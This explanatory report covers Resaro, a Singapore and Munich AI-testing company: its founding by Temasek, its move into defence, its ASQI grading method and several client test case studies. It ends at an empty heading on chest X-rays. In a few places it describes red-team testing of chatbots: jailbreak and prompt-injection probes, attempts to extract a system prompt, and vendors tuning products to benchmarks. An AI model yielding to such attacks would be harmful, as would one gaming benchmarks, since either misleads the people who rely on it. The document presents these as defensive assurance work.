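# Resaro: Singapore's third-party AI assurance and testing company

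## What is Resaro, who founded it and who pays for it?

Resaro tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for the organisations that build, buy or use them. It has joint headquarters in Singapore and Munich. Temasek, a Singapore state-owned investment company, founded it, and business directories give the year as 2023. The name combines the first two letters of "responsible", "safe" and "robust", according to Resaro's *Our Story*.

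Resaro sells testing software and the services of testing specialists. Its main software product is the Approved Intelligence Platform, which it markets to engineers and managers on its home page, *AI Testing and Continuous Validation* (as of December 2026). Engineers get an automatic pass or fail each time they change a model. Managers get a record of the evidence behind a decision to launch a system or hold it back, which they can show to a board or regulator. The platform can run inside a customer's own network without an internet connection, which is important for customers with secret data.

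Another product, Clarity, makes deepfakes (synthetic video, audio, images and text) so customers can measure how well their detectors catch them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2025), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, lists Clarity in its company directory as having more than 30 generation algorithms and quarterly updates.

Resaro's earlier services looked more like a consultancy's. Its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists four: technical evaluation of models before or after purchase, stress-testing, advice on managing risk, and training for executives and technology teams.

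### AI assurance and third-party testing

AI assurance means evaluating an AI system and communicating the evidence so that others can judge whether to rely on it. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program that flags possible tumours in chest X-rays, and the maker reports that it finds 95 of every 100 tumours. The hospital needs to know whether that figure holds for its own scanners and patients, how many healthy people the program would flag by mistake, and how it performs on blurred images. Assurance involves answering these questions and explaining the results so that managers who cannot read code can act on them.

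The maker of the X-ray program will have tested it already. The maker knows the system best and can fix the faults it finds, but it also chooses the test images and wants to make the sale. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and it can test the program on the very X-rays the program will have to read. But it may not have anyone who knows how to design such a test. In an early job advert on Epicareer's *Computer Vision Engineer* page, Resaro argued that most enterprises lack this ability, and its business is to supply it. A third-party tester neither built the system nor operates it, so it has no product to defend, but the maker or the hospital often pays for its work.

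A test counts as third-party when Resaro's staff run it, but not when a hospital's engineers use Resaro's software, the Approved Intelligence Platform, to test a system the hospital has bought. Resaro sells both the software and the testing service under the description "independent, third-party AI assurance provider", so anyone who receives a result from the software needs to ask who ran the test.

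April Chin, Resaro's co-chief executive, defines assurance a little differently, as the techniques, processes and practices that aim to give confidence that an AI system works as intended (*Opening note by April Chin, Co-CEO of Resaro*, 2025). Confidence alone is an odd aim, since a good test sometimes makes a buyer lose confidence and decide not to buy. Governments have adopted the same vocabulary. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was exploring how to support quality in a market for AI assurance services.

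### Temasek and the founding team

Temasek founded Resaro, according to the note accompanying *Investing in Trustworthy AI* (Chia, 2025), a speech by Temasek's deputy chief executive, Chia Song Hwee. The speech, given on 26 May 2025 at an AI assurance forum that Temasek and Resaro organised in Singapore, is the fullest account of Resaro's origin. Chia said that Temasek began to look closely at AI in 2019, recognised a potential demand for assurance then, and kept judging when the time was right to offer something. He made a largely commercial case for assurance, saying that in healthcare, finance and public services, a supplier that meets strict standards can win valuable contracts that others cannot. As a warning, he cited Apple's "butterfly" keyboard of 2015, a thinner design that failed when dust got into it and led to lawsuits and a redesign.

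Temasek says on its website that it "set up" Resaro, which it lists alongside minden.ai, the firm behind a consumer rewards programme. The World Economic Forum's guide for investors includes Resaro among Temasek's venture-building efforts, according to Resaro's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors*. Venture building means an investor starts companies itself instead of only buying into existing ones.

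Temasek formed a small AI team in 2019, and in 2021 it founded Aicadium, a company that develops AI products with the businesses Temasek owns or part-owns. Neither step shows that anyone had a testing company in mind. Chia, looking back on 2019 six years later, claimed only that Temasek had seen possible demand.

The newsletter Techzi reported in *Ex-Temasek Execs Join AI Safety Startup Resaro.ai* that Liu Feng Yuan was a co-founder and that April Chin had joined him from Aicadium and Wendy Wan from Trustana. Techzi described Resaro's ties to Temasek and Aicadium as unclear, but Temasek's later statements have clarified its own ties to Resaro.

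Liu had started BasisAI, an AI company that Aicadium later bought. Before that, he was chief data scientist of the Singapore government and built up the data science and AI group in its technology agency, according to Asian Scientist's *Liu Feng-Yuan*. Chin worked on responsible AI at BasisAI from 2019 and spent more than a decade in the Administrative Service, the senior policy corps of Singapore's civil service, according to *Ms April Chin*, her biography on the government conference site for Singapore International Cyber Week. Much of the early team therefore came from a company that a Temasek subsidiary had bought. The two accounts of the founding probably describe the same event, in which Temasek decided to create the company and people already connected to Temasek built it.

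Liu's exact title is unclear. Techzi calls him a co-founder, while a profile on a data-broker site, *Employment History of Feng-Yuan Liu*, lists him as an adviser to Resaro and a former vice president of Aicadium. Such profiles are often wrong or out of date, and he may have held both roles at Resaro at different times. Resaro's own account of its history names no individual founder. Techzi is the only source for Wan's role, and it gives her no job title. Chin's role is much better documented. Resaro first presented her as managing partner and chief executive for Singapore, and later as co-chief executive. Tech Europe's *April Chin* entry still listed her as co-chief executive for a conference in June 2026.

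### Growth and leadership

Resaro had help in its early days from a second state-backed body, SGInnovate, which promotes start-ups in advanced science and technology. The Epicareer advert described Resaro as "a startup supported by SGInnovate". Applicants had to apply through SGInnovate's jobs platform, so the support included help with hiring. It is unclear from the advert whether it also included money.

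Resaro opened its Munich office in 2025 as a co-headquarters and appointed two people to lead the work in Europe (Resaro, 2025). Olly Salzmann became chief executive for Germany, and later co-chief executive of the whole company alongside Chin. He had been a partner at the accountancy firm Deloitte and a director of IT audit at the engineering group Siemens. Sebastian Hallensleben became chief trust officer. He came from VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and its standards, and he chaired the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that drafts AI standards at the European Commission's request. His appointment was significant for a small testing company because he had helped write the standards that testers may one day use to assess products.

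Stanimir Arnaudov joined later in the year as chief technology officer. According to Resaro, he had been vice president of software engineering and AI at Rheinmetall, Germany's largest defence technology company, where he built a department of more than 100 engineers. His team wrote software for vehicles and command-and-control systems. Earlier he had led work on safety-critical software at BMW.

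Resaro is far smaller than the department Arnaudov left. In June 2026, Built In Singapore's *Resaro* listing showed a founding year of 2023 and 17 employees, without separate counts for Singapore and Munich. The *Resaro* entry in FounderNest, another business directory, gives the same year and a range of 11 to 50 employees.

### What is public about the money

Neither Temasek nor Resaro has said how large Temasek's stake is, how much capital it put in or how much revenue Resaro makes. FounderNest lists Resaro's total funding and funding status as "Not available". The list of articles in Resaro's *Sitemap* in May 2026 included awards, appointments and partnerships, but no funding round or annual accounts. Temasek is the obvious source of the first money because it founded the company, but that does not establish that it still owns all of Resaro or covers the running costs today. Company registers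 are the most likely place to find the shareholding, since the business operates through two limited companies, Resaro Singapore Pte. Ltd. and Resaro Europe GmbH.

JobLeads' *AI Quality Architect* advert, for a post at the Singapore company, gave a salary range of S$90,000 to S$120,000. If each of 17 employees earned about that much a year, wages alone would come to between S$1.5 million and S$2 million. This is a rough guess based on a single post, and it doesn't show how much income the company has.

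Resaro sells products and says that defence and security agencies trust it, but it does not name them or give the value of any contract. It has announced a partnership with Temus, a digital services firm that Temasek also established. Temus offers its clients Resaro's testing to help them turn pilot projects into working systems. Some of Resaro's business may therefore come through Temasek's other companies, but neither partner has published how much.

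### Selling to government agencies

Resaro is also a member of Spark, IMDA's programme for young technology companies. According to IMDA's *Spark Guidelines*, one purpose of the programme is to use government demand to help such companies find their first reference customers in Singapore. A reference customer is one that a new supplier can cite when pitching to others, and a government agency is a persuasive one.

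Resaro says it has "green-lane" status, meaning that agencies give it priority and can buy from it through a simpler process. Enrolment does not guarantee a contract. Under terms described in a 2018 factsheet, IMDA required Spark companies to pass a separate evaluation before they could reach government buyers. It could also cap the length and value of their contracts, based on its view of their working capital and ability to deliver. The terms may have changed, but the 2018 version shows that IMDA was concerned that a public body might give a large job to a start-up that could not finish it.

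Spark has a sister scheme called Accreditation, and IMDA (2019) promised companies in that scheme that government agencies would consider them first. Resaro's announcement blurs the two schemes by calling its Spark status an "accreditation". Chin argued that Spark membership "signals the trustworthiness of our products early on", because IMDA examines a company's finances and technology. That is a fair argument about Resaro as a supplier, but membership doesn't show whether a particular test by Resaro was good.

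### The turn to defence

According to the Epicareer advert, the new engineer would evaluate computer vision, software that interprets images, for use in law enforcement and healthcare. Resaro reports that soon afterwards, in June 2024, it won an award from the accelerator of Cap Vista, the investment arm of Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency. The accelerator invites start-ups to propose solutions to national security problems. Cap Vista's *Solicitation 2024 1.0* (2024) describes a process that begins with written proposals and ends with a pitch to an evaluation panel. Resaro addressed the problem of detecting fake videos quickly and effectively by proposing a way to evaluate the detectors.

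Resaro published no sum for the award. Cap Vista's *Tech Highlights* says Resaro was selected to demonstrate the platform by benchmarking deepfake detection, which is a smaller commitment than a contract to supply the armed forces. In a later round on cyber security, Cap Vista's *Solicitation for Cyber Resilience Solutions* offered each winner a fully funded trial. If the 2024 terms were similar, the award paid for a trial and gave Resaro a defence organisation to cite.

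Resaro's interest in defence therefore predates its Munich office, though the company did not mention defence when it announced the office. But the city suited its move into defence. New defence firms have joined the region's older manufacturers as Europe rearms against Russia, according to Digital Journal's *Defence tech hub Munich booms as Europe rearms* (2026). When Arnaudov joined from Rheinmetall, Resaro gained a senior figure who had built software in the defence industry.

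A partnership with TUM Venture Labs, the start-up hubs of the Technical University of Munich and its entrepreneurship centre, then made defence an explicit part of Resaro's work. Resaro agreed to stress-test the AI of the labs' defence start-ups early in development, including against jamming, spoofing and deepfakes. It wants to keep new systems from stalling between the laboratory and military use. Resaro attributes these delays to the pressure that a rush of defence start-ups puts on traditional procurement. Start-ups that go through the programme would carry a "trust label". Resaro also plans to feed what it learns into NATO and EU testing frameworks.

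So far these are intentions. The announcement names no start-up, gives no fee and reports no completed test. The design is also awkward because Resaro would validate prototypes that it had helped to harden.

Resaro Europe also belongs to the university's Security and Defense Alliance. TUM's *European security, defense, and technological sovereignty* lists 15 partners besides the two founding universities, including Airbus Defence and Space, the missile maker MBDA and the military AI company Helsing. TUM Venture Labs' *Expanding to Aerospace / Defense* lists Resaro as a founding partner. Membership brings the company into contact with firms whose systems it would like to test, but is not evidence that any of them has hired it.

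A 2026 job advert on Built In Singapore, *Solution Architect / Implementation Manager*, is the clearest sign that Resaro is moving towards defence and police work. Resaro wanted someone to run workshops with defence and law enforcement agencies and work alongside their teams, and preferred candidates who had already held a government security clearance. It still does civilian work, and its home page would suit a bank's engineers as well as an army's. Defence and police customers seldom publish test results, so outsiders will be able to check less of Resaro's work as it wins more of these customers.

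## How does Resaro test an AI system and grade its quality?

Resaro grades AI systems with the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI). Each ASQI is a set of quality indicators for one kind of use, such as customer service chatbots or deepfake detection. Each indicator covers one aspect of quality, and the system gets a separate grade on each, from A (best) to E. Resaro does not combine the grades into a total.

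Hallensleben (2025), in *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, compared buying AI to buying a car from a dealer who answers every question about speed, safety and running costs with "trust me". Car buyers would not accept this, because they are used to comparing fuel consumption, stopping distances and crash ratings that someone other than the dealer has measured. AI buyers often have only marketing material, or scores for the underlying model from which they can learn little about the whole product. Organisations that build their own AI have a similar problem, because their engineers have no agreed point at which to stop refining a system and launch it.

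The fullest account of Resaro's method is *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a May 2026 report by Resaro and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Resaro led the work on the report, so it is the developer's own description of its method.

### Choosing what to measure

According to its *Prove It. Ship It* page, Resaro starts a third-party test by asking the client for a description of how the system will be used, some initial test data and access to the system's API, the interface through which testing software can send it questions. The client also names the governance framework that the evidence should support. The description has to cover working conditions as well as the task. For example, speed under heavy load is critical for a tool that a whole company will use, but much less so for one used by a team of five.

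The tester then identifies the system's two or three core tasks. For example, a chatbot that answers from a document library has to find the right passages and write an answer from them. Where possible, Resaro takes task definitions from standard catalogues so that it can reuse indicators on other vendors' products. Standards groups are still writing those catalogues.

Next come the indicators. Resaro words each one as a question that a manager can understand, with five possible answers. Its draft index for customer chatbots covers eight areas:

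- relevance
- accuracy
- consistency when users phrase the same request differently
- recognition of questions outside the chatbot's job
- avoidance of bias
- control of offensive output
- avoidance of promoting competitors
- resistance to "jailbreaking", meaning attempts to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules

The item on competitors, which matters to a shop but hardly at all to a public library, shows how far an ASQI can depart from a general safety test. At the launch of the May 2026 report, about 45 practitioners took part in a session that included drafting indicators for real uses, according to Resaro (2026).

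Resaro suggests about two dozen indicators on its ASQI web page but recommends around fifteen in the May 2026 report. In both, it argues that too few indicators hide important differences and too many overwhelm the reader. It presents the number as a practical compromise, so the change does not affect the rest of the method.

Resaro rejects a single total score because it would combine different qualities. Suppose one chatbot gets an A for accuracy and an E for protecting personal data, while another gets a C for both. Both average a C, but a hospital should not use the first, though it could perhaps use the second.

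For the same reason, Resaro wants the indicators to be independent of one another, a principle that the 2026 report adds to the seven in Hallensleben's essay. A high grade for accuracy should not hide a low grade for robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change. Complete independence is hard to achieve. One robustness test adds typing errors to a question and checks whether the answer is still correct, so a chatbot that already gets most answers wrong will do badly on that test too. Separate grades still help, but a buyer should not count related failures as separate problems.

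### Turning test results into grades

Each indicator needs at least one test that software can run and repeat. The tester looks for something observable that reflects the quality being graded. For data protection, for example, software can check whether personal data appears in the system's answers. Partnership on AI and Resaro want the tests to use realistic tasks and representative data, with the system set up as it will be in service.

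They describe every indicator as having automatable tests. Hallensleben (2026), in *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, makes the more cautious claim that technical tests can measure quality "to a large extent". His claim is more convincing, because software can count leaked phone numbers but is much less reliable at judging whether a reply to a bereaved customer is tactful.

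Resaro converts test scores into grades. In the 2026 report, the scale runs from inadequate performance, through basic operational adequacy, to the state of the art. Hallensleben's earlier essay instead described the lowest grade as the one a buyer would choose if it did not really care about that indicator. Buyers can therefore use the scale both to state what they need and to see what a system achieves. A buyer could require "at least B for accuracy" in a tender before seeing any product, then compare each product's grade with that requirement.

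Few systems will earn an A on everything, so the deployer has to decide where a lower grade is acceptable. For example, a chatbot for a company's own staff probably needs less protection against malicious users than one open to the public. The decision also depends on how well people do the same job and whether someone will check the system's output.

Good grades are not legal approval. Hallensleben treats regulatory compliance as the baseline a buyer should expect from any product. Some test evidence can support a compliance file, but the deployer still has to meet the law's other requirements.

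### The open-source tool and the commercial platform

ASQI Engineer is Resaro's open-source software for running these tests and grading the results. Anyone can download it, inspect the code and write their own index. It runs each test package inside a Docker container, a sealed software environment that holds everything the test needs. Results are easier to reproduce because the test runs in the same environment on different computers.

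The user writes configuration files that identify the system and list the tests to run. A further file, the score card, sets out how to turn each measurement, or metric, into a grade. The documentation, Resaro's *ASQI Engineer*, gives this example for a dummy test that lets users try out the software:

| Score on the test | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | A |
| At least 0.8 but below 0.9 | B |
| Below 0.8 | C |

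In the example, a system that scores 0.87 gets a B. The grades there stop at C, whereas a full ASQI has five. Score cards can also use pass or fail, as the documentation shows for a security test.

Many of the test packages come from other developers. Garak, for instance, tries more than 40 kinds of attack on a language model. Resaro's own chatbot simulator plays customers with different personalities and has multi-turn conversations with the chatbot being tested. In such a test, one model can play the customer while another judges the chatbot's replies.

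In version 0.5.4 of ASQI Engineer, Resaro lets users combine several metrics in a formula. The formula can include a "hard gate", a condition that the system must meet however well it does elsewhere. For example, a data protection indicator could give the system an E if it leaks any medical record, whatever its average result. Users could also build the kind of overall score that Resaro warns against, so buyers need to see the formula behind a grade.

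There is little public evidence that other organisations use Resaro's method or tool. The OECD's catalogue lists both the method, *Resaro AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, and the tool, *Resaro AI Solutions Quality Index Engineer (ASQI Engineer)*, with no use cases for either. This is weak evidence of low use, because users have to submit the cases themselves and many would not bother. The OECD does not vet the tools, so a listing is not an endorsement.

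Resaro also sells the Approved Intelligence Platform (AIP), which covers more of the work. Engineers can use it to build a test dataset from their own text and images and fill the gaps with synthetic examples of rare or difficult conditions, according to Resaro's *Approved Intelligence™ Platform* page. According to the OECD's entry, *Resaro's Approved Intelligence Platform (AIP)*, the platform is based on a proprietary "trust ontology", a structured set of concepts for describing trustworthy AI. Outsiders can read ASQI Engineer's code and sample score cards, but they cannot check an AIP grade in the same way unless Resaro or its customer shares the details.

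### Plans for a European standard

Resaro wants ASQI to be used beyond the company. In September 2025, Hallensleben's *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* presented it as a first step towards standards, initiated by Resaro and others. By May 2026, preparations were under way to standardise it at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, according to the report with Partnership on AI.

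Preparation is an early stage, so this evidence suggests that ASQI is not yet an ETSI standard. ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group* page describes the group's work on AI testing and auditing, including test methods for machine learning, documentation and continuous auditing, but does not mention ASQI. Another ETSI group may be handling the proposal, or it may be too early for ETSI to list it.

Even a finished ETSI standard for ASQI might not help a company comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a product that conforms to "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European committee that Hallensleben chairs is drafting those standards separately from ETSI. An ETSI standard could still be useful to buyers if it fixed the indicators, tests and grade boundaries for a particular use, because two testers would then grade by the same criteria.

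### A chatbot for crime statistics

In 2026 Resaro tested a chatbot for the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The ministry had long published its annual crime statistics as a PDF of several hundred pages, and it wanted citizens to be able to ask questions and get factual answers. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up documents and then answers from them.

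The official chatbot was due to launch a few weeks before a state election. A wrong crime figure could have become a campaign issue, and users might have tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something offensive. The ministry asked Resaro to test it before the minister decided whether to launch.

Resaro chose twelve indicators, covering factual accuracy, safety, efficiency, and robustness to repeated questions, odd spellings and off-topic questions. They also covered security, including resistance to prompt injection, in which a user hides or inserts instructions that make the chatbot ignore its own. Resaro tested this in single messages and over longer conversations, where an attacker can work towards the goal gradually.

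Resaro ran the tests on AIP and reported the results at two levels. The twelve grades formed the core of the recommendation to the minister. Ministry staff could also look at individual prompts to see where the chatbot failed and judge whether those failures mattered. This detail is important because a grade cannot show whether the errors involved obscure questions or major ones, such as the murder rate.

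The minister approved the chatbot's launch, and according to Partnership on AI and Resaro, it has performed in line with expectations since. Euro Security's *Police crime statistics for 2025* probably describes the same chatbot, which helps users of the state's new security website understand the crime figures.

Their account shows how a public body can use an ASQI, but it does not let an outsider judge the chatbot. They publish some of the questions and grade descriptions, but not the chatbot's grades, the number of prompts, or any minimum grades the ministry had set. They also do not say what "expectations" meant or who checked the chatbot's performance after launch.

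### A legal research assistant

Resaro's test of a legal research assistant was more informative. The assistant also uses RAG, answering lawyers' questions from a collection of judgments and legislation. The May 2026 report does not name it, but it is probably LawNet AI, which the Singapore Academy of Law built. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a test of LawNet AI with a similar focus on incorrect and incomplete answers.

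Resaro designed the test around three risks. The first was a wrong or incomplete answer being used in a lawyer's argument. The second was a leak of confidential information, so Resaro tried to extract material such as the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the model) and counted how often it succeeded. The third was inconsistent answers, so it repeated questions word for word, then varied their spelling, vocabulary or tone, to see whether the legal conclusions changed.

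Resaro used two measures of accuracy. Correctness is the share of claims in a reference answer that also appear in the assistant's answer. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the assistant's answer that the retrieved text supports.

An invented example shows how much faithfulness and correctness can differ. Suppose a lawyer asks when a court will cancel a judgment against someone who failed to appear, and an expert's reference answer makes ten claims. The retrieved text supports all six claims in the assistant's answer, but only four of them match claims in the reference answer. Faithfulness is therefore 100% (six out of six), while correctness is 40% (four out of ten). A lawyer who relied on the assistant's answer would miss six of the expert's ten claims.

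Resaro's results were similar, though it reported them only as "high" and "low". Faithfulness was high, but the assistant often failed to retrieve the most relevant sources in its collection. This gave the engineers a specific fault to fix, since a better language model would have helped little if the search kept returning the wrong cases.

The two measures would not have been enough to locate that fault. In the invented example, the assistant might have retrieved all the right cases and then left out six of the expert's points. A tester has to examine the retrieved passages separately to tell whether retrieval was at fault, and Resaro did assess retrieval as a separate task.

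Correctness, as defined here, is also closer to completeness than to its everyday meaning. An answer could contain all ten reference claims and five false ones and still score 100%. The faithfulness score would drop if the retrieved text did not support the false claims. But if those claims came from a retrieved judgment that a higher court had since overturned, both scores could be perfect even though the advice was wrong.

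### How much a grade can prove

A grade depends on the boundaries set by whoever writes the score card. In ASQI Engineer, that can be Resaro, the deployer or the company selling the system. The tool can also grade saved results without rerunning the tests. If someone lowered the boundary for an A from 0.9 to 0.85 in the sample score card, the system with 0.87 would rise from B to A without improving. There are good reasons to revise a boundary, but a buyer should ask whether the tester fixed it before seeing the results. Resaro has invited outsiders to help define standard thresholds for its draft chatbot index, so these were not settled when it released the draft.

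Comparing grades is harder still. A B for an X-ray program doesn't mean the same as a B for a shop's chatbot, because the indicators and tests differ. Two shop chatbots can be compared if they are graded using the same index, questions and boundaries. But the more closely Resaro tailors an index to one customer, the fewer other products that customer can compare. Hallensleben proposes writing each index for a class of similar uses and leaving some flexibility within it. This is sensible, but buyers won't benefit much until several testers adopt the same index.

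The grade also depends on the judge's accuracy. People can check whether a legal answer contains a particular claim, but this is slow, so testers often use another language model. Partnership on AI and Resaro do not say who or what judged the claims in the legal test. A model can misread a legal exception or rate a fluent answer above a correct one, and even a small error rate can change a grade. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 bad answers out of 1,000, and the judge catches 18 of them but wrongly rejects 3% of the 980 good ones. It will report about 47 failures, more than twice the true number. Human experts should therefore mark a sample of the same answers, and the tester should publish how often the model's marks matched theirs.

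A system can also pass every test prompt and still fail in use. One that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent prompts without a failure. So a clean run of 300 leaves a failure rate of up to about 1% possible at 95% confidence, or as many as 500 failures a year for a service that answers 50,000 questions. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and represent real use. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated questions. A clean run is also weak evidence of how the system would handle attackers, who look for the one prompt that works.

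Partnership on AI and Resaro warn that vendors tune their products to well-known benchmarks until the scores stop reflecting real ability. The same could happen to an ASQI if it became popular and its questions were public. A tester can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but this makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

Partnership on AI and Resaro also accept that testing gives only "a snapshot of system performance and safety" and cannot guarantee either over the long term. A deployer may switch to a new language model, and a legal database constantly gains new judgments. ASQI Engineer makes the old tests easier to repeat after such a change, but someone still has to update the reference answers when the law changes.

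## What has Resaro tested, and what did it find?

Besides the crime statistics chatbot and the legal research assistant, Resaro has published accounts of testing five other kinds of system: a tool that drafts school testimonials, an anti-money-laundering assistant, deepfake detectors, facial recognition systems and software that reads chest X-rays. Three of these accounts date from 2024. AI models have changed so much since then that those results are now mostly of historical interest, but the accounts still show how Resaro works.

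### School testimonials in Singapore

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built a tool called Appraiser to help teachers write testimonials for university and scholarship applications. The teacher enters a student's achievements and notes on character, and a language model writes a draft. The teacher edits it and the school's heads approve it. GovTech worried that the model might describe students differently by gender or race. Teachers enter the student's gender so the pronouns are right. They do not enter race, but a model can often guess it from a name.

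GovTech hired Resaro to check Appraiser before its wider release. There was no record of how teachers would use the tool, so Resaro wrote its own sample of prompts, according to *Resaro's Bias Audit*, a case study that the OECD listed in October 2024. The team invented student profiles by combining personal qualities, academic results and activities outside class. It then gave each profile one of eight names, which together covered two genders and four races (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Eurasian). Appraiser wrote 3,520 testimonials from these profiles. If two students had the same record but different names, any consistent difference between their testimonials would point to bias.

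One classifier rated how positive each testimonial was, and another how formal. The team also sorted the adjectives into seven groups linked to gender stereotypes, including leadership, assertiveness, sociability and concern for others, and calculated each group's share of the adjectives in a testimonial. They then used regressions to estimate the effect of gender and race on each measure, holding the student's qualities and achievements constant.

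GovTech found no statistically significant difference in tone or formality by gender or race at the 95% confidence level. It called the small remaining differences negligible in an article that Resaro republished as *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials*. It also found no significant differences in adjectives, even across combinations of gender and race. The students' own qualities did have significant effects. For example, drafts were more likely to contain assertive adjectives if the profile mentioned a competitive nature.

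This is good evidence against a large bias in what the team measured. If the team used the names equally often, each gender had about 1,760 testimonials, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. But each race had only two names, one male and one female, and other names might have produced different results. The formality classifier was trained on Yahoo Answers posts, so it may not be good at detecting differences in formality between testimonials that are all fairly formal.

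GovTech's conclusion that Appraiser "does not produce biased testimonials" is too strong, because a count of adjectives would miss some kinds of bias. For example, a draft could credit a boy with leading a project and a girl with helping on it.

The team also read a sample of the drafts and found two problems that the automated measures had missed. In a small proportion of drafts, the model had invented characteristics or drawn unsupported conclusions about a student. It also lacked the local knowledge to understand some Singapore school awards and programmes. Resaro suggested guardrails to nudge teachers to give the right amount of detail, and advised teaching them about the tool's limits. In its case study, Resaro reports that changes to the product's design and guardrails later addressed both problems, but does not describe the changes.

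GovTech did not think the invented details should delay the launch, because it expected teachers to catch them while editing. That relies heavily on editing, the step a busy teacher is most likely to rush. GovTech planned to offer more teachers a trial of Appraiser, and later used the experiment as an example in its testing guide, *Fairness Testing in GenAI*.

### Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant

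Tookitaki sells software that helps financial institutions detect money laundering. Its assistant, FinMate, writes a summary of each suspicious case and answers investigators' questions through a chatbot. Resaro tested both functions in 2025 for the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a Singapore testing programme.

Resaro had no real customer data, so it used synthetic cases, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025). It tested 400 case summaries. Half were in English and covered cases involving from one or two people to five or more. Another 100 were in Mandarin, and the last 100 came from deliberately damaged data, with typing errors, nonsensical entries and impossible values such as negative ages. Resaro also sent the chatbot 300 queries.

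Because the cases were synthetic, Resaro knew the correct facts. A language model extracted facts such as amounts, dates and names from FinMate's text, and software compared them with the case data. Resaro measured precision, the share of FinMate's stated facts that were correct, and recall, the share of the important facts that FinMate included. If a case has 20 important facts and the summary states 16, of which 15 are correct, precision is 94% and recall is 75%. Low precision would put false statements into a compliance record, and low recall might leave out the payment that made the case suspicious.

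The software checked some values exactly and compared other text by how similar the wording was. The exact checks were essential because a sentence about a $9,000 transfer is worded almost identically to one about a $90,000 transfer.

To test the chatbot's resistance to misuse, Resaro wrote requests that broke anti-money-laundering policies, generated variations of those requests, and automatically checked whether the chatbot refused. The risks included investigators trying to see other customers' personal information or access a database without permission.

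The work took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's. Computing costs were only about S$290, partly because another company provided free access to language models. FinMate's answers had no consistent structure, so Resaro had to write custom software to extract the facts. Writing that software adds to the cost of a first test, though Resaro could reuse it if the answers kept roughly the same form.

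The AI Verify Foundation's case study gives no precision, recall or refusal rate. Yet Resaro (2025) wrote that its scrutiny had helped "confirm governance controls were airtight". A few hundred queries cannot establish that, even if the chatbot refused every improper request. Tookitaki's founder, Abhishek Chatterjee, said the work had significantly improved the company's testing and made its product more resilient, but he listed no changes to FinMate. The case study recommends better logs, fuller documentation and clearer instructions for handling unusual data, which suggests that these areas caused difficulties.

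Resaro also reported that, in its wider work, the same language model could pass a hallucination test in one system and fail it in another, depending on the prompts and the subject. This supports testing the whole product, not just the underlying model.

### Why deepfake detectors fail on new fakes

Developers of deepfake detectors often report accuracy above 99%. Resaro tested three open-source detectors on a kind of fake missing from their training data and published the results in *The Generalisability Gap*. The article is undated, but it uses a dataset from December 2024, so the detectors are now old.

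All three detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of videos with manipulated faces. Xception was an older specialist model, UCF was designed to work better on new kinds of forgery, and CLIP was a general model of images and text adapted for the task. Resaro tested them on DeepAction, a set of videos of people doing things such as walking through a park or vacuuming a living room. Video generators made the fake clips from written prompts.

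The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing would score 50%. Without further training, the detectors scored between 67% and 71% on individual frames. After training on DeepAction videos, they scored 95% or more.

A detector learns whatever separates real from fake in its training examples. In a face swap, that might be a faint mismatch where the new face meets the original video. A scene generated from scratch has no such mismatch, so a detector trained on face swaps may be relying on a clue that isn't there. Even among face forgeries, a detector trained on one generation method often struggles with another, as *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) explains. The problem was still unsolved in 2026, when Delibasoglu's *Cross-Domain Generalization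 Limits of Vision Foundation Models in Facial Deepfake Detection* described traditional detectors as overfitting to the traces left by particular generators.

The 95% scores are also inflated, because the extra training used videos from the same generators as the test. Resaro therefore retrained Xception several times, each time leaving out one generator. Its performance on videos from the omitted generator fell significantly, especially for AnimateDiff, Runway and Veo, but barely changed for Stable Diffusion. This result is more relevant than the 95% scores to a bank that has to detect fakes from new generators.

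CLIP's fault was easier to fix. Its internal representation already separated real videos from fake ones quite well, but its final layer, which turns that representation into a verdict, used it poorly. Resaro retrained only that layer, and the AUC rose from 71% to 94%. Keeping a detector current may therefore take fairly little work, provided someone can supply examples of the new fakes.

The test set contained 399 videos, but only 19 were real, a limitation that Resaro acknowledges. One false alarm among those 19 would change the measured false alarm rate by about five percentage points. Even a detector with no false alarms on 19 independent videos could still wrongly flag up to about 15% of real videos, at 95% confidence. Nineteen is far too few to estimate how often a detector would raise false alarms in a newsroom or court that mostly handles genuine footage.

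### Facial recognition on small devices

Resaro compared facial recognition systems from several vendors for a confidential client. The systems ran "on the edge", meaning on the device itself rather than on a remote server. Resaro described the work in *Resaro's Performance and Robustness Evaluation*, which the OECD listed in October 2024.

Well-known benchmarks, including one run by the US standards agency NIST, were designed for systems running on powerful servers, and some vendors did not sell the algorithms they had submitted to NIST. Resaro therefore tested all the vendors' systems in the same way, using a dataset that imitated the client's working conditions. It measured the computing power each system needed and looked for the causes of missed faces and false alarms. It also tested the systems against presentation attacks, in which someone tries to fool the camera, for instance by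 holding up a photograph.

Buyers had to trade speed against accuracy, and performance also depended on image quality and the size of the face in the image. The client presumably received a comparison of the vendors, but the public account has no error rates or ranking. Resaro says it also checked for differences by gender and skin colour, but does not report whether it found any.

### Chest X-rays in primary care

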